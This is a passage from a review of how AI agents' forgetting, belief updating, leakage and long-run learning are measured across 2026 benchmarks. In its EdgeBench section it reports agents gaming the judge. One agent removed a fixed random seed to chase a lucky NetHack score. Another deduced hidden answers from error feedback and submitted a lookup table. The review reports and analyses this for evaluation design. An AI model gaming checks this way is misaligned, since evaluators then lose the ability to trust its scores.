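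They conclude that higher plasticity consistently reduces stability. Their evidence for overwriting is strong, because the rules visibly disappear from the prompts. The general trade-off is less certain, because on the longest stream Meta-Harness learned the least and also had the largest losses. The gain and the later loss are also both calculated partly from accuracy just after a block, so a lucky result at that point makes an agent appear to learn more and forget more.

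Meta-Harness looked very stable on two of the streams only because its acceptance rule rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without the rule, its losses rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points on the databases and from 0.5 to 5.5 points on the two kinds of request.

### Helpful and harmful histories

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the retested task fixed and varied what the agent did between tests. For 120 programming tasks and, separately, 120 tool-use tasks, they first estimated how the tasks affect one another by giving a model one task as an example and measuring whether it did better or worse on another. Three models voted on whether each effect was positive, neutral or negative.

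Each sequence begins with a test on one task, the probe. The agent then works through five tasks that should help with the probe, takes the probe again, and continues through 100 more tasks, repeating the probe after every 6 to 12. In a helpful history, 70% of those 100 tasks should help with the probe, and in a harmful history, 70% should interfere with it. Only the tasks between probes update the agent's memory, so the agent cannot improve by storing its attempts at the probe. Yang and colleagues generated 50 sequences for each condition and ran each five times, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with eight memory systems.

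They average the rises and falls after the second probe separately, calling the rises backward transfer and the falls forgetting. Subtracting the falls from the rises gives the net change, which is closer to the original meaning of backward transfer. Combining this net change with the change since the first probe shows how much the five warm-up tasks contributed. The table gives these figures in percentage points for five of the systems on the programming tasks.

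| Memory system | History | Gain from warm-up | Net change afterwards | Average change since first probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Helpful | 6.0 | −5.3 | 0.7 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | Harmful | 20.0 | −14.9 | 5.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Helpful | −0.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Harmful | 17.2 | −10.2 | 7.0 |
| Clin | Helpful | 5.6 | −2.4 | 3.2 |
| Clin | Harmful | 16.8 | −9.8 | 7.0 |
| SimpleMem | Helpful | −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
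| SimpleMem | Harmful | 11.6 | −5.8 | 5.8 |
| AWM | Helpful | −2.0 | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| AWM | Harmful | −1.2 | −7.2 | −8.4 |

After the warm-up, all five agents did worse with a harmful history than with a helpful one. But four of them had gained far more from the warm-up in the harmful condition, even though it consisted of five helpful tasks in both conditions. The probes probably differed between conditions, since a task can serve as the probe in a harmful history only if many others interfere with it. These four agents may therefore have forgotten more in the harmful condition partly because they had gained more during the warm-up. Despite their losses, they did better on the later probes than on the first.

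On the tool-use tasks, seven of the eight systems had slightly less forgetting with harmful histories than with helpful ones. An effect estimated from a single example may not predict what happens when an agent accumulates many experiences of longer, multi-step tasks.

### Separating a larger harness from accumulated memory

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents lose old abilities when developers add to the harness. It has 17 streams and 802 tasks, drawn from simulated business workflows and Agents' Last Exam, a set of varied software tasks. In each stream, the harness gains tools, skills (written procedures) or helper agents over three to six stages, starting with those the most tasks need. It never loses any, so old tasks can still be solved the same way.

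In deployment mode, the researchers start a new agent with an empty memory at every stage and test it on old and new tasks. If it does worse on an old task than an earlier stage's agent did, accumulated memory cannot be the cause. In the other mode, the agent learns from a separate set of tasks at each stage and carries its memory forward.

Comparing the two modes separates the causes of a loss. Suppose new agents score 0.60 on some old tasks with the original harness and 0.50 with the larger one, while an agent that keeps its memory falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The larger harness alone lowers the score by 0.10. The remaining 0.15 of the drop for the agent with memory involves that memory, either because later learning damaged it or because old notes work badly with the new tools.

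The largest loss on the project page for Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* is 34.7%, for helper agents on Agents' Last Exam. It occurred in deployment mode, so it came from the larger harness and not from memory. The loss is relative to a very low base. With the full set of helpers, the agent solved about 4% of 63 tasks, or between two and three, so losing a single task could lower the score by about a third. Ke and colleagues' own summary gives a drop of 46.4% for helper agents, compared with 12.1% for tools and 13.8% for skills. The two figures for helpers differ, which is another reason not to rely on the exact size of the loss.

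A larger harness can also help overall. On the business workflows, an agent solved 30.2% of tasks with the full list of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task was known to need, though it used nearly three times as many tokens with the full list. Yet backward transfer was still negative as the list grew, meaning the agent failed some tasks it had solved earlier.

Memory sometimes made up for this. MemToolAgent, which stores experience of using tools, raised the success rate on the same workflows to 38.6%. It reached 37.9% when it had every tool from the start, so adding tools gradually does not seem to have hurt its learning. But agents that kept old abilities did not always learn new ones. When the harness gained skills, GEPA improved on earlier tasks from Agents' Last Exam by 14.9%, but its forward transfer, which measures performance on newly introduced tasks, was −4.0%.

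### Sessions that never reset

In a real job, files, messages and earlier mistakes carry over as well as memory. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) builds task sequences from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro. GAIA2 simulates everyday applications such as email and calendars (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026), and SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding tasks. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents which did well on isolated tasks became noticeably less reliable when their history, files and earlier errors carried over. It also reports that training agents on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. Voss gives no scores, so the size of either effect is unclear.

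An agent's score on an old task can drop because its earlier actions changed the environment, rather than because it forgot something. For example, if an agent deletes a calendar entry during its third task and needs it for the eighth, it may fail the eighth even with perfect memory. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by restoring the files while keeping the agent's history, and by wiping the history while keeping the files.

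The same ambiguity affects a related result from *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), which has 32 everyday projects that can take thousands of steps. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a complete project than on the same subtasks in isolation. Later subtasks depended on earlier decisions and files, so earlier mistakes could explain some of the difference.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of a reset by clearing the working environment once during a long data analysis. The reset helped on tasks where the uninterrupted agent had done badly and hurt where it had done well. Clearing the environment may have removed accumulated errors along with useful work, but the way the tasks were grouped also biases the result toward this pattern. The benchmark grouped them by the uninterrupted agent's accuracy on the same turns used for the comparison. Some tasks were in the low group through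 bad luck and would probably have improved in any second run, while some in the high group would have declined. Grouping the tasks by a separate uninterrupted run would remove this bias.

### Noise and remembered answers

Chance can look like forgetting in any retest. Chen and colleagues count a fall in accuracy as forgetting but a rise as zero, so random falls and rises do not cancel out. With 50 tasks and eight attempts at each, the difference between two tests of an unchanged agent could have a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, which would produce about 1.4 points of apparent forgetting on average. This could explain much of ReasoningBank's average loss of 1.9 points, but not GEPA's loss of 13.0 points on requests with missing details.

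Random variation is even more likely to look like forgetting when each test is a single pass-or-fail task. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of passing. It will pass the first test and fail the second a quarter of the time, and do the reverse equally often. A benchmark that averages the falls and the rises separately across runs would report, on average, 25 points of forgetting and 25 points of improvement, although the agent's chance of passing never changed. Averaging the signed differences gives the correct answer of zero on average.

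Retesting only the tasks that an agent passed can also make it appear to forget. If it always has a 70% chance of passing each task, it will fail about 30% of the retested tasks. Retesting the failed tasks as well avoids this bias.

Noise can also hide real forgetting. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval for a change in accuracy can be as wide as ±20 points, so a loss of 10 points could go unnoticed. More attempts at each task narrow the interval. Retesting a frozen copy of the agent that has done no other work in between shows how much of a change is due to test noise, but not how much the result would vary if the agent learned from the stream again. Ye and colleagues found that adding memory increased the variation between complete runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, so measuring forgetting reliably requires several complete runs.

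Saved answers can hide forgetting. If the retest repeats an earlier problem, an agent that saved the answer can pass even after losing the method. Saved answers can also make an agent appear to forget a skill it never had, if it passed the first test by copying an answer and later deleted it. Using new problems of the same kind for both tests prevents both errors, provided the agent cannot store anything from the tests.

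## Replaying a changing world with dated information

Retesting an agent for forgetting assumes that the old answer is still correct. That answer is often out of date because a price has changed or a later report has contradicted an earlier one, so an agent can remember it perfectly and be wrong. To test whether agents revise their beliefs, researchers give them documents or events in date order, let them respond after each batch, and compare their beliefs with what was true or happened next.

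The events can be real, as in a replay of past news, or scripted. Replaying real news tests agents on the kind of change they will meet in practice, but researchers cannot choose what changes. Scripting the events lets researchers make a particular belief become false at a particular time.

### The Brier score

Replays of real events usually ask for forecasts, because a forecast does not alter the event and every agent can therefore receive the same news. The standard measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not,

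Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of 0.4, reads an article, raises its forecast to 0.7, and the event occurs. Its score improves from (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36, to (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the event had not occurred, the same increase would have worsened the score from 0.16 to 0.49.

If an agent forecasts p for an event whose true probability is q, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. Over many questions, the agent therefore does best by reporting its honest estimate.

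A single outcome cannot show whether the move from 0.4 to 0.7 was justified. By Bayes' rule, it was justified if the article was 3.5 times as likely to appear when the event was going to happen as when it was not, because that factor turns odds of 2 to 3 into 7 to 3. If the agent then reads a second article repeating the same report and applies the factor again, its forecast rises to 0.89 without new evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method that can weaken each update to reduce this double counting. The paper also compares update rules on the same sequence of evidence, so that differences in searching cannot affect the result.

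### Three months of news in FutureSim

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from December 24, 2025 to March 28, 2026, which is later than the tested models' training data. It used language models to generate 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles. About half the questions concern international politics or war, and 23% concern sport. All 330 are open from the first day, and each closes when its answer becomes known.

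On each simulated day, the agent can search news articles published up to that date and revise any of its forecasts. When it moves to the next day, it sees the answers to any questions that have closed. The searchable collection starts with 7.12 million articles and grows by 244,000 during the simulation.

The agent has to think of the possible answers itself. It can name up to five for each question, with probabilities that add up to at most 1. Goel and colleagues adapt the Brier score to

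Brier skill score = 1 − Σ(p(o) − y(o))²,

where the sum covers every answer the agent named plus the correct one, and y(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Higher is better here. Full confidence in the correct answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1.

For example, one question asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister. Goel and colleagues show a forecast in which GPT 5.5 gave the eventual winner, Balendra Shah, a probability of 0.34 and four other people 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. The forecast's score was 1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²), or 0.51.

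The researchers ran GPT 5.5 in Codex, Qwen3.6 Plus in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 in Claude Code, three times each. GPT 5.5 did best, and by the end its top answer was correct on about 25% of the questions. The three open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen) finished with negative Brier skill scores, so they would have scored higher by making no forecasts. GPT 5.5 was overconfident. In 27% of its wrong final forecasts, it gave the wrong top answer a probability of at least 0.5.

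These low scores partly reflect the choice of questions, because Goel and colleagues removed those that models could already answer confidently using news from before June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports much stronger AI performance on that benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

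### Why a good final forecast is not enough

Suppose one agent raises its forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 after reading an article, while another forecasts 0.7 on the first day and never reads the news. If the event occurs, both finish with a Brier score of 0.09. A control that cannot update keeps each agent's first forecast, so it scores 0.36 for the first agent and 0.09 for the second. Updating therefore improved the first agent's score by 0.27 and did not change the second's.

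This control requires no extra runs, because researchers can score the first forecasts. *FutureSim* scores every day's forecasts against the eventual answers, so the control is the starting point of each agent's curve.

The final score also doesn't measure how quickly an agent updates. Suppose a question is open for ten days and the article appears on the third. An agent that updates at once has an average daily Brier score of (2 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.09)/10, or 0.144. One that waits until the last day averages 0.333, although its final score is the same. *FutureSim* tells agents that earlier forecasts count too, which gives them a reason to update promptly.

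Forecasts can also get worse before they get better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) repeatedly records an agent's probabilities while it researches a question. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first record to 0.160 at the last, but not steadily. In one case, the agent gave a probability of 0.98 that a price would reach $188 because it had found a daily high of $189.33. It later learned that only prices after the question's creation counted. More news about the price would not have corrected this error, because the agent was wrong about the question's rules.

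### What the FutureSim ablations show

Comparing an agent with a control that cannot update shows whether updating helped, but not whether the agent could have used the news better. Goel and colleagues tested this by varying what information GPT 5.5 could access and when.

| Setting for GPT 5.5 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full simulation with daily news | 24.8% |
| Full simulation with no news after the first day | 17.9% |
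| Each question asked separately, one day before its answer was known | 31.2% |
| The same, with one search using the question's title | About half of 31.2% |

Daily news added 6.9 percentage points compared with the frozen collection. The agent without fresh news could still revise its forecasts, but doing so made it more confident and made its probabilities worse, until its Brier skill score was negative.

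The third setting works like a reset control, because the agent has no earlier forecasts or notes. The fresh agent beat the full simulation by 6.4 points, so accumulated experience did not make up for the demands of following hundreds of questions at once. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent adapts inefficiently. But the fresh agent worked on one question at a time, so the gap combines the effects of old beliefs, attention and effort. Giving the fresh agent its old forecast and notes, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of old beliefs. The fresh agent's Brier skill score was not significantly better, because it distributed probabilities poorly among the possible answers.

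In another experiment, all five models started from Qwen's weak first forecasts. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek improved by similar amounts, GLM improved less, and Qwen barely improved. None reached a Brier skill score of zero, even though the agents could see that their forecasts were scoring below it. Goel and colleagues attribute this to anchoring: the agents stayed too close to their starting forecasts. However, the prompt told agents not to redo a forecast from scratch unless they found specific new evidence, and this instruction may have caused some of the apparent anchoring. Running the experiment without it would show how much.

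All three models in the memory ablation did worse when they could not write notes. Notes helped agents keep a reasonable forecast when a search returned only weak or outdated evidence. But they also caused some overconfident mistakes, because agents treated their own earlier reasoning as fact. The agents without notes could still see their latest forecasts and the answers to closed questions in a file, so this ablation measures the value of notes, not of all past experience.

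Goel and colleagues also built their own harness. It reports how much context is left, keeps separate notes for each question, makes the agent update its notes before each new day, and suggests a forecasting routine. Qwen and GLM improved over the simulation only in this harness, while DeepSeek improved in both harnesses. Opus's probabilities were also more reliable in the new harness than in Claude Code. They developed the harness on older questions with another model, which reduces the risk that they tuned it to the test. But they introduced all the changes together, so the comparison does not show which ones helped.

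More reasoning raised GPT 5.5's accuracy up to the "high" setting, but the next setting brought no further improvement. Turning reasoning off lowered the Brier skill score more than accuracy, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped the model choose sensible probabilities.

In a final experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see the average of one another's forecasts. Their forecasts converged, while those of copies working separately drifted apart. The connected copies were slightly more accurate, but they already had this advantage on the first day, before they had seen any average, so sharing forecasts cannot explain all of the advantage.

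### Finding evidence and judging it

An agent may forecast badly because it did not find the important article or because it misread it. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested research and judgment separately on 1,417 yes-or-no questions. Models forecast first from their own research in a stored collection of web pages, then from research summaries that others had prepared. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

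| Model | Own research | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus forecast best when it did its own research, but Gemini forecast best with the supplied summaries. Opus's lead therefore came from finding better evidence rather than judging the same evidence better. Each agent made only one forecast per question, so the experiment does not test updating. The same method could test updating if researchers gave every agent the same articles in the same order and compared how far each forecast moved.

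### How information search can reveal the future

A replay is fair only if the agent cannot see information from after the simulated date, and search engines' date filters do not guarantee this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions, searching for pages from before each question opened. Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

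The researchers then had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.24 with no pages, 0.24 with clean pages, and 0.11 with pages that leaked major information or the answer. The clean pages had not helped, so an evaluator who did not notice the leaks would have credited the whole improvement to good research. Because the researchers selected questions with a known leak, the result shows how much leakage can distort scores but doesn't measure its effect on a typical benchmark.

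Later information can get into the test in four ways, which require different checks.

| Source of later information | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pages written after the event | A frozen collection that ends on the simulated date | Pages stored under the wrong date |
| Old pages edited after the event | Copies saved at the time | Pages that nobody saved |
| Search rankings shaped by later events | A ranking system built before the period, or the same supplied documents for every agent | With supplied documents, the ability to search |
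| Facts in the model's training data | Questions from after training, and a run without search | With no search, whether a good forecast came from memory or sound reasoning |

Pages edited after publication are hard to catch because their dates look right. When Goel and colleagues tried the Brave search service, an agent searched for the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics on the simulated date of January 30, 2026, and received a wiki page dated January 9. The page already named the medallists from the February 8 race. El Lahib and colleagues found a 2016 article with unchanged text but a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. *FutureSim* avoids both problems by using copies of articles saved at the time and blocking access to the live web.

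A search engine's choice of pages can reveal what happened later, even if the pages themselves contain no later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results featured conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date. To prevent this bias, *FutureSim* ranks articles with a model that finished training in mid-2025, before the simulated period.

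### When the model already knows the answer

A frozen collection does not help if the model learned the outcome in training. Liptay and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because its training data extended to January 2026 and it showed knowledge of outcomes from late 2025. According to FutureSearch, Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, after the last *FutureSim* question closed, so testing that model fairly would require newer questions.

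Evaluators often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that a similar comparison can suggest leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern evaluators usually interpret as leakage. The training data could not have contained those answers, but it was more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months.

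Even a partial memory can inflate a score. Suppose an agent with no memory of the outcome would forecast 0.4, but a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7. The Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, the same improvement as when the agent learned from an article, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent remembered or learned.

Zhang and Stadie propose comparing the model with an older one whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the newer model's Brier score is 0.12 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model's scores on the same two groups are 0.18 and 0.21. The newer model's score worsens by 0.08 and the older model's by 0.03, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.05. This works only if both models' scores would have worsened equally without leakage. An older model that is too weak to benefit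 from recent knowledge will make leakage look larger than it is.

### Noticing that something has changed

An agent that misses a change cannot revise its beliefs to reflect it. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can wait for an event and respond to it. It has 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications, such as email and stock trading, where scripted events happen whether or not the agent acts. In one task, the agent watches a job page and applies if a new role mentions a particular software tool.

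Some tasks also require memory. An agent can tell from the current page whether a post has 100 likes, but it must remember the starting number to tell whether the post has gained 100 more. In 20 tasks, the expected event never happens, so an agent that always announces success near the end will fail them.

The researchers gave each of three models two ways to wait. In one, the agent slept for a chosen time and then checked the page again. In the other, the harness checked the page every second and called the model only when new text appeared. Completion rates ranged from 46% to 75%. When tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of the 100 at a median cost of $0.48 when the harness checked the page, and 56 at a median cost of $4.65 when the agent checked it.

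A companion article, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, reports that GPT-5.4 with the sleep method unexpectedly succeeded only 70% of the time on tasks in the ten-minute version where nothing happened, because it sometimes stopped early to report that the event had not occurred. *SentinelBench* measures attention more than adaptation, since an agent can pass without getting better at later tasks. But a similar test could help explain why an agent in a replay kept an outdated belief, by showing whether it had looked at the new information.

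### Conflicting and changing sources

In *ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the agent must decide which source to believe as new evidence arrives. The benchmark has 12 workplace scenarios with 337 rounds of questions and 45 updates. Each scenario contains a few hundred messages and several files, generated from a hidden account of what really happened. In one scenario, a direct message gives the length of an outage as four minutes, while a monitoring log records 47. Later messages or files may settle a conflict or reverse an earlier conclusion. The agent must also learn the user's preferences, such as a liking for tables, from corrections.

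The 15 models tested in the OpenClaw harness had completion rates ranging from 54.1% for GLM-4.7-Flash to 78.3% for GPT-5.5. The harness also made a large difference, since GPT-5.5 completed only 59.3% in Claude Code. Ji and colleagues rank models by a composite score that also rewards unbroken runs of correct answers. That ranking depends partly on question order, so the completion rate is easier to interpret.

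Case studies of the errors suggest that the kind of update matters more than the number of updates. Agents usually coped when new evidence added to what they already believed, but often failed when they had to reinterpret earlier evidence, for example by recognising that a repayment had been partial, not full. This is plausible but rests on a small set of cases. A more direct test would compare the two kinds of update at the same length and position in a scenario.

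An agent can answer a *ClawArena* question wrong for reasons other than keeping an outdated belief. In the case studies, all eight configurations failed some of the same tasks because of strict formatting rules, even though the agents had usually identified the facts. The overall score also combines revising beliefs with resolving conflicts and following preferences. To isolate revision, researchers could run the same agent with and without the updates, then compare the results only on questions whose answers the updates changed.

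### When old memories are worse than none

If an agent adds new notes but never removes old ones, its memory can become a disadvantage when conditions change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with 50 streams of 160 simulated tasks. The agent chooses a tool for each task and is told whether it succeeded. The right tool stays the same at first, then changes for some tasks, then reverses completely, then changes back.

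| Memory | Success during the full reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only (keeps every note in use) | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| TEPA (withdraws notes that new evidence contradicts) | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did well while its notes were still correct and scored low only after the reversal. A memory that overwrote an old note only after a new success also scored 0.210, because the system kept following the old note and rarely found the tool that now worked.

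TEPA counts how often each note succeeds (s) and fails (f), and estimates its reliability as

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

TEPA withdraws a note when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to withdraw a well-established note, because a note with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall below the threshold. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note if the note's recent success rate falls below 0.34, which it can check after as few as three outcomes. TEPA made about two errors in each 40-task reversal, mostly in the first few tasks. When it could not withdraw notes, TEPA's success rate fell to 0.211.

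However, a fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in this experiment, and it followed its notes mechanically. A language model might detect that two notes conflict, or stop using one that keeps failing. The system also had exact information about which notes concerned the same subject. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted that information 20% of the time, TEPA's success rate fell to 0.777.

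In a separate test, they did have a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer questions from a list of changing facts. On questions that needed only one fact, it scored 0.583 with append-only memory and 0.890 with TEPA. Replacing each old fact with the newest one also scored 0.890, so TEPA's more elaborate rules did not raise the score when the new facts were stated directly. This test had no run without memory, so it does not show whether having outdated facts was worse than having no memory.

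Other experiments show that outdated facts can mislead language models, some more than others. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares contexts of equal size with and without obsolete facts, so the amount of text cannot explain any difference in accuracy. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete facts, but with them Qwen2.5 answered only 33 correctly and Qwen3 answered 65. The questions came from a single history, so the size of the effect could differ for others.

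A fuller test varies what the agent has in memory. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) uses four conditions: no memory, a correct memory, an outdated memory, and both the correct and outdated values together. An agent that fails only with the outdated memory trusts what it has stored but can choose the correct value when it sees both. If an agent also fails when it sees both, giving it the correct value will not be enough, and the harness may need to remove or label the outdated one.

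## Long runs on one problem: learning or more attempts

An agent that spends twelve hours on one problem may raise its score by learning from its failures or just by trying more solutions. To tell which, researchers have to compare the long run with independent attempts that use the same total budget.

### EdgeBench and its scaling law

*EdgeBench* (2026), which the AI research group ByteDance Seed released in July, measures how agents improve during such runs. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning, software engineering, optimization, professional work, formal proofs and games. Each involves at least 12 hours of work for an agent. Human experts averaged 57.2 hours on the tasks with recorded times. In one task, the agent has to use raw data from two detectors to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves.

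The agent can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate program, the judge, which runs hidden tests and returns scores, error messages or other feedback. Five models made three 12-hour runs on each task. Some further runs lasted 28 or 72 hours. The researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of interaction in all.

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score followed an S-shaped curve called a log-sigmoid:

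S(t) = C / (1 + (m/t)ᵝ).

Here t is the time spent on the task and S(t) is the best score so far, out of 100. C is the ceiling the curve approaches, m is the time it takes to reach half of C, and β sets how steeply the curve rises when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With β = 1, an agent reaches half of C at time m, three quarters at 3m and nine tenths at 9m, so each further gain takes longer.

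The formula fits closely, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for all five models. The formula is therefore useful for forecasting average scores, whatever causes the improvement.

### Why the curve does not establish learning

S(t) is the best score so far, so it can never fall, and more attempts can raise it without any learning. If an agent's chance of solving a problem stays at 10% on every attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after 10 attempts and 88% after 20. This effect is small in EBR-bench, which counts the better of two games, but it can be larger in EdgeBench, where an agent can submit its work hundreds of times.

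While building the benchmark, the developers saw agents exploit this. In a task based on the game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. In a fluid dynamics task, an agent learned the hidden answers instead of how to solve the problem. It worked them out from the judge's error figures over more than 400 submissions, then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table. The best submission based on physics scored 0.165. The developers revised or excluded the affected tasks, limited submissions and tested variable behaviour on several hidden seeds. These changes reduce the benefit of luck, but a best-so-far score still favours an agent that tries more often.

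Averaging over tasks can also hide runs that don't improve. Suppose 100 runs start at zero. Sixty stay there, and each of the other 40 jumps once to 100, at a different time. The average climbs smoothly to 40, although no run improved gradually and most did not improve at all. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), an article that accompanies the paper, some individual runs rise steadily, some level off early, and others are stuck for hours before a breakthrough. The formula fits better as the researchers average over more tasks, so the high R² describes the average and not a typical run.

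Luck alone can even produce the same formula. Suppose each part of a task's score is a separate discovery that the agent makes by chance, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having made it by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Some discoveries are easier than others, so let λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/m, which gives many low rates and a few high ones. The average over all the discoveries is then

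t/(t + m) = 1 / (1 + m/t),

which is the log-sigmoid with β = 1. Setting C to 54.8 and m to 0.81 hours makes this no-learning model match the 2-hour and 12-hour scores of Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five models. It then comes within 0.3 points of the four scores in between.

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | No-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
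| 8 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

Opus 4.8 may still have learned something, but the shape of its curve cannot show whether it did. The *EdgeBench* paper derives the log-sigmoid from a different model, in which each partial success makes others easier to reach. It compares the log-sigmoid with a Weibull curve, which it treats as the natural curve for repeated sampling, and finds typical errors of 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.404 for the Weibull. That difference is tiny on a 100-point scale, and the paper accepts that fit alone cannot decide between such similar curves. Even a clearly better fit for the log-sigmoid would not rule out luck, because repeated sampling on tasks of varying difficulty can also produce a log-sigmoid.

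The record of a single run can show more about learning. In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge's feedback showed that the largest remaining error was in the motion of the two black holes. The agent then concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64.2 to 89.0 with 17 submissions in about an hour. Blind search would be unlikely to focus on the weakest part at the right time. This run shows that feedback can guide an agent, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

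### The claim that learning speed doubles every three months

The researchers define learning speed as the gain in score over two hours. To compare generations of models, they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first submissions scored about the same, an average of 6.87 points. The two-hour gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A trend line through the two best models at each release date gives a doubling time of about three months.

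More frequent attempts do not seem to explain the trend, because newer models did not consistently submit more often. A larger share of their submissions set a new best score, but this could come from greater skill rather than learning during the run. For example, each attempt might have a 20% chance of success instead of 10%.

Matching the first scores only partly rules out this explanation, because an agent may submit a rough version early just to get feedback. Suppose two agents each submit an empty outline and score 7. One already knows how to write the full program and does so over the next two hours. It will appear to learn much faster than the other, even if it ignores the feedback. The trend is good evidence that newer agents make faster progress from a similar first score, but showing that they learn faster would require a no-learning control for both old and new models.

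### One long run against six short ones

A suitable control gives independent attempts the same model, tools and total budget as the long run, and uses the same rule to select the final answer. *EdgeBench* ran such a control for Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The agent either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, with the best score kept. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of six attempts.

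The 6.9-point difference is better evidence that experience helped than the fitted curve is, because both conditions benefit from taking the best score. But the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its knowledge, which could also have raised its score. If a program takes three hours to write, an agent can't finish it in separate two-hour attempts, even if it has nothing to learn.

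A third condition would separate these effects. Every two hours, a fresh agent would receive the latest program or proof but no notes, conversation or record of earlier feedback. Its advantage over the six independent attempts would measure the value of continuing unfinished work, and any further advantage of the continuous agent would measure the value of experience. The researchers already have 28-hour runs on 80 tasks, so they could also compare the score after 24 hours with the best of two 12-hour runs.

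The length of the attempts can change which method wins. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three methods of evolutionary search, in which a model writes a program, a scorer rates it, and the model then edits the better programs it has found. They made 40 separate runs of 200 steps for each method and task, then calculated the results of every way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. On a task about planning data transfers, one method, EvoX, came last with one run and first with 40. The best division also varied with the task and the total budget. EdgeBench's six two-hour attempts are one way to divide the budget, and another might narrow or widen the gap.

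### What counts as an equal budget

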